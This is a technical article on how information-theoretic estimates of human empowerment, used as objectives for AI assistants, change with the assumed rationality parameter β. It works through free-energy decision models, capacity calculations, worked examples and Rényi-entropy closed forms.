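# How Estimates of Human Empowerment Change with Assumed Rationality

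## Empowerment, default behaviour and the inverse temperature

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general drive for animals and robots. They argued that, other things being equal, an agent benefits from staying where it could bring about many different futures. Computing empowerment requires a description of which actions lead where, but no goal or reward. This makes it attractive for AI assistants, which could try to raise a person's empowerment without first finding out what the person wants.

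The standard measure of empowerment assumes that a person can use every available option perfectly. Real people act partly out of habit, overlook options and press the wrong button. Models of bounded rationality (decision-making with limited time, attention or computing power) often represent these limits with one number, the inverse temperature β. At β = 0 a person acts purely by habit, and as β goes to infinity the person becomes a perfect optimiser. Lowering β will usually lower an estimate of someone's empowerment, but it is less obvious whether it also changes which of two situations counts as more empowering.

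### Four buttons

Suppose that a person sits in front of four buttons and four lamps, and that an AI assistant can change which button lights which lamp. How much influence does a given wiring leave to the person? Information theory answers in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and four equally likely outcomes carry two bits. The general formula for this uncertainty, the entropy of a variable S, is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. For the person's action A and the resulting state S it is

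I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) stands for the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once an onlooker knows the button.

If each button always lights its own lamp and the person presses all four equally often, the onlooker has 2 bits of uncertainty about the lamp before the press and none after seeing the button, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, the onlooker knows the result in advance, so H(S) is 0 and the mutual information is 0 however the person presses. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result, and so has no control over the world.

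Mutual information also depends on how often the person presses each button. Someone who presses the first button 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time produces only 1.36 bits on the reliable panel. To get a number that belongs to the panel alone, Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could produce. Communication engineers know this maximum as the channel capacity, the most information that a noisy line can carry per use. Standard empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to resulting states:

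E = max over p(a) of I(A;S).

The reliable panel scores 2 bits and the panel with one shared effect scores 0.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when each action has one certain result, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an open grid can step in four directions or stand still. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment near it, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises instead, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also control the box's position.

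Noise lowers the score faster than one might expect. Suppose each of the four buttons works properly half the time and otherwise lights one of the four lamps at random. The capacity falls from 2 bits to about 0.45, less than half the 1 bit of a reliable on-off switch. This capacity is easy to calculate because the noise is symmetrical. For less symmetrical noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, finds the capacity numerically.

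### What the maximum leaves out

The "max" in the definition of empowerment is used to score a state, though it can be misread as a prediction of what the person will do. To achieve 2 bits on the reliable panel, the person would have to press each of the four buttons at random with equal probability, but nobody predicts that they will. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state" and separate it from any model of what the human will do. Salge and colleagues had made the same distinction earlier. They explained that the calculation assumes a controller that is free to act, however it actually behaves, and that even an agent that seeks out high empowerment does not choose its actions from the maximising distribution.

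The standard measure therefore takes no account of human limits. The panel scores 2 bits both for the engineer who built it and for a visitor who cannot read the labels. This is defensible as a description of what a place makes possible. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to capture what an agent could do in principle, and one can fairly object to any measure of freedom that shrinks because a person is tired. But an assistant that acts on the score will change things for the tired person rather than an ideal one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include the absence of bounded rationality and of goals among the reasons for replacing the standard measure.

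One option is to drop the maximum and use the mutual information that some assumed behaviour produces. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does this and calls the result "effective empowerment". The paper illustrates the idea with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key is supposed to score higher even if it does not choose to leave, but this holds only if the assumed behaviour gives some probability to using the key. For a person whose habits never lead to the door, the mutual information is the same with or without the key. The estimate therefore still depends critically on which model of the person is chosen.

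### The price of leaving a habit

Free-energy models describe such a person. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) gives the example of someone with savings to invest, who reads up on the options and asks at the bank. The money earns nothing during the search, so at some point the saver has to weigh a better investment against more searching. Ortega and Braun represent what the saver would do without deliberation as a default policy, π₀, which gives each action a probability. Deliberation changes π₀ into a new policy, π, and the penalty for the change grows with the distance between the two policies.

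The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that are rare by default. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, the gain that the person expects from it. The free-energy policy is the π that maximises

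J(π) = Σ π(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

The factor 1/β is the price of one nat of departure from habit. A high β makes deliberation cheap.

Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, solves the problem in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

U(a) − (1/β)[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] − λ = 0.

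Rearranging gives ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) = βU(a) − 1 − βλ. The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only set the overall scale, and

π(a) = π₀(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(βU(a)).

π(a) is proportional to the default probability times the exponential of β times the utility. Because J is strictly concave, this is its only maximum. The value there is (1/β) ln Z, which physicists call a free energy; hence the name. The model borrows only the form of the equations from physics, so its temperature is not a physical one.

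Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the KL divergence cost from three requirements. The cost of narrowing the possibilities down to an event must depend only on the event's probability, add up over successive steps, and be higher for rarer events. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, also interpret the cost in terms of search. Someone who draws options at random until one falls in a target set of probability p needs 1/p draws on average, and the cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

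The requirements are reasonable, but they are not observations of people. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) offers a looser defence, in which KL divergence can stand in for any resource because using more of a resource must go with processing more information. That argument shows only that effort rises with divergence. Twice the divergence might take twice the effort or ten times the effort, and a constant penalty per nat assumes the former. The exponential form of the policy does not depend on that assumption. If one caps the divergence and lets the person do as well as possible within the limit, the same formula follows, with β set by the limit.

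### One choice at four values of β

Suppose a person wants a door to open and has three buttons. Button A never opens it, B opens it half the time and C always does. If utility is the probability that the door opens, A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. By habit, the person presses A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1.

At β = 1 the weights are 0.6·1 = 0.6 for A, 0.3·e^0.5 = 0.495 for B and 0.1·e = 0.272 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.366, gives the probabilities in the second row below. The third row is calculated the same way, and the first and last rows are limits.

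| β | Presses A | Presses B | Presses C | Door opens | KL divergence from default (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the useless button A is still the most frequent choice. Button C overtakes A at β = ln 6, about 1.8, and overtakes B at about 2.2. The person presses C 95% of the time when β reaches about 8.2. The bottom right figure, 2.30, is ln 10. This is consistent with the search interpretation, since a person who drew actions from habit until C came up would need ten draws on average.

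A theorem in Ortega and Braun (2012), *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, supports reading β as the number of options that a person samples before choosing the best, but only when β is large. For whole-number β, the gap between the free-energy policy and the distribution of the best of β samples lies below a bound that shrinks exponentially as β grows. However, the bound contains a constant, and it exceeds 1 when β is smaller than that constant. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem does not constrain the gap for small β, where habit matters most.

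An action with zero default probability stays at zero for every finite β, because multiplying zero by an exponential still gives zero. If a model leaves an option out of the person's habits altogether, the person will therefore never choose it, however careful they are assumed to be. The usual statements about the perfectly rational limit require a default that gives every action some chance. The default also matters when actions tie. If B and C both opened the door for certain, the formula would keep the default's 3-to-1 ratio of presses between them, however large β became. Ortega and colleagues give the limit as a uniform choice among the best actions, which is right only when the default gives those actions equal probability. Bhandari gives the general rule that the default breaks ties.

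### What a value of β means

A value such as β = 3 indicates how rational someone is only relative to the scale of the utilities, because β enters the policy only through the product βU(a). Doubling every utility therefore has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. (Adding a constant to every utility has no effect, since it cancels in Z.) If the example had expressed the chance of an open door in percentage points, from 0 to 100, the person in the third row would have had a β of 0.03 and pressed the same buttons. Ortega and colleagues describe the inverse temperature as an exchange rate between information and utility, so its value depends on the units of both.

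From here on, for a person who pursues a goal, utility is the probability of attaining that goal, from 0 to 1, and the exponential has base e. Heitzig and Potham score attainment on the same range, with a discount for delay, and point out that this natural scale avoids the usual problem that utility functions have no unique unit. With this convention, if two actions are equally habitual, and one is certain to succeed and the other certain to fail, the odds that the person chooses the successful one are e^β to 1. These odds are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, 20 to 1 at β = 3 and 148 to 1 at β = 5. Most published estimates of β from experiments use other units, such as points or money, and must be converted before they can be compared with these numbers.

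Even with the scale settled, a person's β need not be constant. Suppose a person can use a fixed limit of 0.66 nats of information per decision. With the three buttons above, that limit corresponds to β = 3. If every button becomes half as likely to open the door, the same limit yields the same presses, but describing them now requires β = 6. Whether people behave as if β or the information limit were fixed is an empirical question, and using a single β for all situations assumes that β is fixed.

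### Why an assistant has to assume one

Researchers have begun to build assistants on objectives of this kind. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training a language model to write the predictable parts of a text or program, on the grounds that they carry little empowerment, and to leave the design decisions to the human. Heitzig and Potham's assistant uses an explicit model of how people act given their goals, and their analyses often assume a person with a finite β. An earlier design, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also gives the assistant a simple model of human decision-making that includes a default policy.

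An assistant makes an assumption about a person's rationality even if its designers never mention β. If it maximises channel capacity, it assumes the person can exploit every distinction that the environment offers; Heitzig and Potham remark that the standard measure corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational actors. If it uses mutual information under the person's past behaviour, it assumes that old habits will carry over to any new options it creates. Capacity-limited estimates fall between these two. They either model a free-energy person pursuing goals and measure how strongly the outcomes reflect those goals, or penalise departures from the default within the capacity calculation itself.

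The same parameter appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers infer what people value from their choices between pairs of model outputs. In the usual model of those choices, β expresses how reliably people pick the better output. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard approaches hold β fixed, and instead varies it with the likely reliability of each piece of feedback. In RLHF, β governs what a system infers about people's values, whereas in an empowerment objective it governs which situations the system will try to bring about.

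An assistant choosing between two wirings of the panel needs to know only which one scores higher, so an error in β is harmless if it leaves their order unchanged. If a lower β shrank both scores but kept their order, the assistant could assume a perfect optimiser and still choose correctly for someone who acts mostly out of habit. But if the order changes at some value of β (a rank reversal), an assistant that assumes a β on the wrong side of that value will pick the wiring that leaves the actual person with less influence, even though its own estimate shows a gain.

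## Exact results: the two ends of the range and the path between them

A free-energy person follows habit when β is zero and optimises perfectly when β is infinite, but "empowerment under a free-energy policy" can mean two things. In the penalised-capacity estimate, the person wants only influence, and the penalty for leaving the default policy reduces that influence. In the goal-driven estimate, the person pursues a goal with a free-energy policy, and the estimate measures how strongly the outcome depends on the goal.

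At β = 0, the penalised-capacity estimate is usually above zero, while the goal-driven estimate is always zero. As β goes to infinity, the penalised-capacity estimate converges to standard empowerment, but the goal-driven estimate may converge to a lower value or even fall back to zero.

### Influence minus the cost of leaving a habit

Let P(s′|a) be the probability that action a leads to state s′. The penalised-capacity estimate is

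F(β) = max over p of [ I(A;S′) − (1/β) KL(p‖π₀) ],

with both terms in nats. To find the best p, it helps to divide the mutual information among the actions. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes out the identity: mutual information is an average of KL divergences. Let D_a be the KL divergence of action a's outcomes from the average outcomes,

D_a = Σ P(s′|a) ln(P(s′|a)/P̄(s′)), where P̄(s′) = Σ p(a)P(s′|a).

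Then I(A;S′) = Σ p(a)D_a. An action has a high D_a if its effects differ sharply from what usually happens.

The derivative of the mutual information with respect to p(a) is D_a − 1, where the −1 comes from the shift in the average outcomes. With a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, the condition for a maximum is

D_a − 1 − (1/β)[ln(p(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] − λ = 0,

which rearranges to

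p(a) = π₀(a)·exp(βD_a) / Z.

This is the free-energy policy with D_a in place of the utility. Unlike the utility, D_a depends on p through the average outcomes, so p appears on both sides of the equation. The solution is still unique, because mutual information is concave in p and the penalty is strictly convex.

One example is the reliable panel of four buttons, used by the person who presses the first button 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Each button has its own lamp, so D_a = −ln p(a), and the solution to the equation is p(a) proportional to π₀(a)^(1/(1+β)). At β = 1, the best policy presses the first button 47% of the time and each of the others 18%. The estimate is 1.36 bits at β = 0, 1.67 at β = 1 and 1.84 at β = 3, and it approaches 2 bits as β increases.

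The result at the lower limit holds generally. As β falls towards 0, the penalty for each nat of departure becomes so large that the best p approaches π₀, and F approaches the information that the default policy transmits. If the default gives every action some chance, that information is zero only when all actions have the same outcome probabilities, which means the state has no empowerment. A person acting purely out of habit therefore still gets a positive score for any panel on which the buttons do different things. The score comes from variation in the person's habitual actions, whether or not that variation serves any purpose.

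At the other end of the range, where β is large, let p* be a distribution that achieves the channel capacity. The person could adopt p* at a penalty of KL(p*‖π₀)/β, so F differs from standard empowerment by at most that amount, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/β. This argument fails if p* uses an action that the default π₀ never takes, because that action's probability stays at zero for every finite β. As β grows, F then approaches the capacity of the actions that π₀ takes.

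Between the limits F never falls. A small change in β also changes the best p, but at a maximum a small change in p has no first-order effect on the value (economists know this as the envelope theorem). Only the explicit factor 1/β counts, and differentiating it gives

dF/dβ = KL(p‖π₀)/β².

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the slope cannot be negative either. The slope is zero at every β if the default policy already achieves capacity. For example, someone who habitually presses the four reliable buttons equally often has an estimate of 2 bits at every β. If the default policy does not achieve capacity, F at first rises in proportion to β, with a slope of half the variance of D_a under that policy. Slopes differ between states, so one state's estimate can overtake another's even though neither ever falls.

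In this estimate, β multiplies nats of information, but in the model of a person who pursues a goal, it multiplies the probability of success. A β of 3 therefore does not describe the same person in both models.

### Computing the penalised estimate

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from equal probabilities, multiplies each p(a) by exp(D_a), rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. With a penalty, the algorithm can diverge if it is adapted in the obvious way, which is to compute D_a from the current p, set the new p(a) proportional to π₀(a)·exp(βD_a), and repeat. On the reliable panel, each round changes the log odds between two buttons from x to x₀ − βx, where x₀ is the value under the default, so for any β above 1 the values swing ever more widely around the solution.

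A safer route introduces a second unknown, q(a|s′), the probability that action a was the cause of an observed state s′. For a fixed p, the mutual information is the maximum over q of Σ p(a)P(s′|a) ln(q(a|s′)/p(a)), and Bayes' rule gives the best q:

q(a|s′) = p(a)P(s′|a) / P̄(s′).

For a fixed q, setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

Σ P(s′|a) ln q(a|s′) + (1/β) ln π₀(a) − (1 + 1/β)(ln p(a) + 1) − λ = 0,

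and therefore the adapted update

p(a) proportional to π₀(a)^(1/(1+β)) · exp( (β/(1+β)) · Σ P(s′|a) ln q(a|s′) ).

The algorithm alternates between the two steps until p stops changing. Substituting the first step into the second shows that the new p is a weighted geometric mean of the default policy and the standard Blahut–Arimoto step, with weights 1/(1+β) and β/(1+β). At β = 0 the new p is the default policy, and as β goes to infinity the update becomes the standard one. On the reliable panel, the lamp identifies the button with certainty, so ln q is zero and the adapted update reaches the solution in one round.

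Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, use the same alternation for a related problem, maximising a weighted sum of reward and mutual information. They prove that it converges to a global maximum, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Their objective includes a reward, whereas the penalised estimate includes a penalty for leaving the default. That penalty contributes a reward-like term, (1/β) ln π₀(a), and an additional entropy term that changes the exponents.

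The extra term speeds up convergence. *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (He, Saunderson and Fawzi, 2023) shows that Blahut–Arimoto algorithms are a form of mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent for problems with constraints. Applying that kind of analysis to the adapted update guarantees that each round multiplies the KL divergence of the current p from the solution by at most β/(1+β). At β = 3, each round removes at least a quarter of the remaining divergence. The guarantee weakens as β grows, and in the limit only the standard algorithm's slower rate is guaranteed.

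Naja, Alberge and Duhamel (2010), in *Geometrical interpretation and improvements of the Blahut-Arimoto's algorithm*, show that each round of the standard algorithm maximises an approximate mutual information minus the KL divergence from the previous round's distribution. With an adjustable step size, the result has the familiar form p(a)·exp(D_a/λ). But taking one such step from the default with λ = 1/β does not give the behaviour of a person with that β, because D_a is calculated relative to the default's outcomes in the step and relative to the solution's own outcomes in the solution. For the person who presses the first button 70% of the time by default, one step at β = 1 gives all four buttons equal probability, which is the answer for a perfect optimiser. The correct probability for the first button is 47%.

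### One useful button among 101

The two limits can be far apart. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, 2011) gives the example of a state with 101 actions, of which 100 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.055 nats, because it takes the odd action about once in a hundred choices. The capacity is 0.693 nats, or one bit, which the agent reaches by taking the odd action half the time and spreading the other half over the remaining hundred.

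When the default policy is uniform choice, the penalised-capacity estimate ranges between these figures. The 100 equivalent actions count as a single option with default probability 100/101, so the formula for the reliable panel also applies here. The odds of pressing the odd button are 1 to 100^(1/(1+β)).

| β | Presses the odd button | Information transmitted (nats) | Penalty (nats) | Estimate (nats) |
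|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.305 | 0.124 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.551 | 0.188 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.672 | 0.117 | 0.555 |
| 100 | 49% | 0.693 | 0.016 | 0.677 |

The estimate passes half of the capacity at a β of about 2.8, but it comes within 0.01 nats of the limit only when β is in the hundreds. Most of the later rise comes from a falling penalty. Between β = 10 and β = 100, the information transmitted grows by 0.02 nats, while the estimate grows by 0.12 nats.

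Jung and colleagues use a nearly identical case, with 100 actions, to support using capacity rather than mutual information under uniform choice. They argue that under uniform choice, many equivalent actions can hide a real option. The effect grows with the length of the plan. In one of their small examples, with two actions per step, the agent can reach two distinguishable results from a particular state, whatever the plan's length. Under uniform choice among action sequences, the effective number of results (e raised to the mutual information in nats) falls from 2 for one step to 1.14 for five, because most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the same dead end. The distribution that maximises mutual information gives 2 at every length.

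Part of their case is that the agent they consider has no controller and hence no default distribution, whereas a free-energy model of a person does have one. For someone who presses unlabelled buttons at random, 0.055 nats accurately describes how much they affect the outcome, but 0.693 nats is closer for someone who knows which button is the odd one. The calculation doesn't show which figure fits a given person.

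### How much of the goal reaches the outcome

The goal-driven estimate starts from a list of possible goals. The person's goal G is g with probability ρ(g), and U_g(a) is the probability that action a attains g. A person with goal g chooses action a with probability π_g(a), which is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(βU_g(a)). The estimate is the mutual information I(G;S′), which measures how much an onlooker would learn about the person's goal from what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this quantity goal revelation and define it for any goal-dependent behaviour, not just free-energy behaviour.

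At β = 0 the person follows the default whatever the goal, so the outcome carries no information about the goal and the estimate is zero for every state, however responsive the panel is. Someone who presses the four reliable buttons at random scores 2 bits on the penalised estimate but zero on this one.

The first departure from zero is quadratic. For small β,

π_g(a) ≈ π₀(a)·[1 + β(U_g(a) − Ū_g)],

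where Ū_g is the average of U_g under the default. Multiplying by P(s′|a) and summing over actions gives the outcome probabilities for goal g:

P_g(s′) ≈ P₀(s′)·[1 + βc_g(s′)], with c_g(s′) = E[U_g(A)|s′] − Ū_g.

Here P₀ is the distribution of outcomes under the default, and E[U_g(A)|s′] is the average utility, for goal g, of the default actions that lead to s′. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions is half the average squared relative difference between them. Averaging it over the goals gives

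I(G;S′) ≈ (β²/2) · Σ P₀(s′) · Var_g[c_g(s′)] nats,

where Var_g is the variance across goals, weighted by ρ. The coefficient is positive if some outcome of habitual behaviour is associated with actions that suit one goal more than another. If it is zero, the estimate either stays at zero or begins with a higher power of β.

In the 101-button example, the estimate rises slowly at first. If the person wants the common effect half the time and the odd one half the time, the coefficient is 0.0049 nats, and the exact estimate at β = 1 is only 0.005 nats. At β = 3 it is 0.06 nats, because a person who wants the odd effect presses the right button only 17% of the time against habits that favour the others by 100 to 1. The estimate then climbs quickly, to 0.27 nats at β = 5 and 0.68 nats at β = 10, close to the limit of 0.693 nats.

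### Standard empowerment as a ceiling

The goal-driven estimate cannot exceed standard empowerment. For a single action, the goal affects the outcome only through the action, so the data-processing inequality gives I(G;S′) ≤ I(A;S′). Standard empowerment is a capacity, the maximum of I(A;S′) over all action distributions, and the person's average behaviour over all goals is one of those distributions. For this reason, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the mutual information under an agent's actual policy, called "on-policy empowerment", as a lower bound on the capacity.

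Over several steps the argument needs more care, because the person reacts to what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a small counterexample to the simple version. Suppose the states are pure noise and the person's single action reports whether the first state matched their goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but the states and the action together do, so the action no longer screens off the goal from the states. Their proof uses directed information instead. This counts, step by step, how much the actions so far help to predict the next state beyond what the earlier states already predict. The result is a chain of bounds:

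floor from attainment ≤ I(G; trajectory) ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ standard empowerment.

The trajectory is the whole sequence of states, and standard empowerment here allows the person to react along the way. The upper half of the chain holds for any goal-dependent policy, so it covers a free-energy person at every β. It describes the modelled person, so it applies to a real person only as far as the model is accurate.

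The second and third terms of the chain differ by what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence, the effect of variation in a person's actions that their goal does not explain. At β = 0, all influence is goal-blind. A perfect optimiser with one best action per goal has no goal-blind influence, so the second and third terms are equal.

The floor at the bottom of the chain uses individual power, which is calculated by raising the probability of attaining each goal to an exponent ζ of at least 1, summing the results and taking the logarithm. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An onlooker who always guesses the goal that the trajectory satisfies will be right at least as often as the person succeeds on average. Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, converts that success rate into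 a minimum amount of information that the trajectory gives about the goal. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, the floor is 0.53 bits.

In a one-step problem, the floor never falls as β rises, because the probability of attaining goal g changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of U_g under the person's policy, which cannot be negative. So if the goals are mutually exclusive and the person can attain each with certainty, the goal-driven estimate approaches log₂ N as β rises. The estimate can collapse at high β only if the goals overlap or the available actions don't reliably attain them.

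Individual power can exceed standard empowerment. Heitzig and Potham show that when each single outcome counts as a goal, a fully rational person's individual power is at least as large as an entropy-adjusted version of empowerment. They add that the inequality stops holding as β falls. The reliable panel with equal habits illustrates this for ζ = 1. Standard empowerment is 2 bits at every β, whereas individual power is 0 at β = 0 and 1.80 bits at β = 3, and reaches 2 bits only as β goes to infinity. The goal-driven estimate at β = 3 is lower still, at 1.24 bits.

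### Goal aliasing

Suppose a person can walk into a library or a café, and an onlooker records which. By habit, they choose each half the time. Each day they want either to borrow a book or to find a free seat, with equal probability. They can always borrow a book in the library and never in the café, so the utilities for that goal are 1 and 0. They find a free seat with probability 0.6 in the library and 0.5 in the café. Standard empowerment is 1 bit because the person can reliably reach either room.

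| β | Library, when wanting a book | Library, when wanting a seat | Goal-driven estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100% | 73% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 100% | 88% | 0.06 |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At low β, the person acts almost the same way whichever goal they have. Around β = 5, they almost always go to the library when they want a book but remain undecided about where to go when they want to sit, so an observer can partly infer the goal from the room. A perfect optimiser goes to the library for either goal, so an observer can't infer the goal from the room. The estimate peaks at about 0.20 bits, a fifth of the ceiling.

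The person's average chance of success rises from 0.53 at β = 0 to 0.78 at β = 5 and 0.80 in the limit. An assistant that used the goal-driven estimate to measure the person's influence would record a decline from β = 5 onwards, even though the person got what they wanted more often. The penalised estimate for the same choice is 1 bit at every β, because the habit of choosing each room half the time already achieves capacity.

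Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it aliasing when different goals lead to the same behaviour. They divide the onlooker's remaining uncertainty about the goal into two parts: uncertainty due to goals that share a policy, and uncertainty due to different policies that produce similar trajectories. They point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, no amount of observation can reveal more than one bit about the goal. The division can mislead at high β because only identical policies count as shared. In the library example, the policies for the two goals are identical at β = 0 and at infinity, so aliasing accounts for the full bit of uncertainty at both ends. At every β in between, the policies differ at least slightly, so the formal aliasing term is zero. At β = 50 the estimate is only 0.003 bits, and the other 0.997 bits are attributed entirely to ambiguous trajectories.

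One might expect information to rise with rationality, since a better decision-maker processes more of it. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) reports such a pattern in a two-task problem, where lowering β steadily reduces both expected utility and the mutual information between what the agent observes and what it does. The difference lies in what the agent pays for. In that model the cost is the mutual information itself. In the goal-driven model the person pays for departing from a fixed default, and the average cost has two parts:

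Σ ρ(g) KL(π_g‖π₀) = I(G;A) + KL(π̄‖π₀),

where π̄ is the person's average policy over all goals. The total rises with β, but its composition can change. In the limit the person in the library example pays ln 2 nats for each decision, all of it for a general shift towards the library and none for telling the goals apart. If the cost were mutual information alone, the person could simply make the library their habit, and the information would be zero at every β.

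Researchers who infer people's preferences from behaviour have found the same effect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a driver whose best manoeuvre is the same whether they prefer high or low speed, so perfect driving doesn't reveal which they prefer. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they prefer high speed and stays in lane if they prefer low speed. They prove that rational behaviour sometimes carries no information about a person's reward function, and that behaviour under the Boltzmann model (the free-energy policy with a uniform default) can be arbitrarily more informative.

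Chan and colleagues also tested simulated people in 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, some degree of it let an observer infer the reward better than perfect rationality did. The advantage was larger with 30 observed steps than with fewer. These observers knew exactly how the simulated person was irrational. When an observer mistook a systematic bias for random noise, inference could be worse than not observing the person at all. The advantage in these simulations therefore supports the arithmetic of the library example, but it doesn't show how often real people's goals coincide in this way.

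### When the upper limit is standard empowerment

The goal-driven estimate approaches standard empowerment as β goes to infinity only if the goals and their probabilities fit the channel. If each goal has a single best action, a perfect optimiser always takes that action, so the probability of each action is the total probability of the goals it serves best. I(G;S′) then equals the mutual information between the action and S′ under this distribution, which reaches the channel capacity exactly when the distribution is capacity-achieving. The goal set must therefore contain at least one goal for every action that a capacity-achieving distribution uses, and the probabilities of the goals must add up to that distribution. As before, the default must also give these actions some probability.

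For the estimate to reach the capacity, tied actions must also have the same outcome probabilities, as the 100 equivalent buttons do. Even in the limit, the default determines how the person chooses among tied actions. If their outcome probabilities differ, this choice adds variation in outcomes that the goal does not explain, and the estimate stays below the capacity.

The natural choice of one equally likely goal per outcome works for the four reliable buttons, where the estimate approaches 2 bits, but not for every channel. For example, if one button always lights the first lamp, and a second lights the second lamp half the time and the first lamp otherwise, the capacity is 0.322 bits, reached by pressing the unreliable button 40% of the time. A perfect optimiser with two equally likely goals, one for each lamp, presses it 50% of the time, and the estimate is 0.311 bits. The loss can be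 much larger. If a designer listed 101 equally likely goals for the 101-button panel, and 100 of them were to produce the common effect, even a perfect optimiser would score only 0.055 nats, the same as someone who pressed buttons at random under the penalised estimate.

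## Exact results: when the ranking of two states reverses

The penalised-capacity estimate F(β) increases faster with β in some states than in others, so the ranking of two states can reverse as β rises. When each action has only one possible result, F has a closed form, and a pocket calculator is enough to find the β at which the ranking reverses. The closed form is a Rényi entropy, one of a family of uncertainty measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961.

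### Rényi entropy

Each Rényi entropy has an order, α, which controls how much rare outcomes count. For a distribution P over outcomes,

H_α(P) = (1/(1−α)) · ln Σ P(s)^α,

where the sum runs over the outcomes with non-zero probability. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 narrows the gaps between them. With α = 1/2, for example, probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01 become 0.9 and 0.1, so a ratio of 81 to 1 shrinks to 9 to 1. At α = 0 every non-zero probability becomes 1, the sum simply counts the outcomes, and H₀ is the logarithm of their number. The formula breaks down at α = 1, where 1 − α is zero, but as α approaches 1 the value approaches ordinary Shannon entropy.

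*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book largely about measures of biological diversity, proves that H_α falls as the order α rises, unless all possible outcomes are equally likely. With n equally likely outcomes, H_α is ln n at every order. Ecologists often use the exponential of H_α, the Hill number, as an effective number of species. A forest with ten species, one of which accounts for nearly all the trees, has a Hill number of 10 at order 0 and little more than 1 at order 1.

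### The penalised estimate as a Rényi entropy

In a deterministic environment, an onlooker who knows the action also knows the outcome, so the mutual information I(A;S′) is just the entropy of the outcomes. Several actions may lead to the same outcome. Let P₀(s) be the total default probability of the actions that lead to s, and let r(s) be the same total under the person's chosen policy. The KL divergence from the default then splits into a cost of shifting between outcomes, KL(r‖P₀), and a cost of changing the proportions among actions that share an outcome. The second cost buys no information, so the best policy keeps the default proportions and avoids it. That leaves

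F(β) = max over r of [ H(r) − (1/β) Σ r(s) ln(r(s)/P₀(s)) ].

Collecting the terms in r ln r turns the bracket into

((1+β)/β) · Σ r(s) ln( P₀(s)^(1/(1+β)) / r(s) ).

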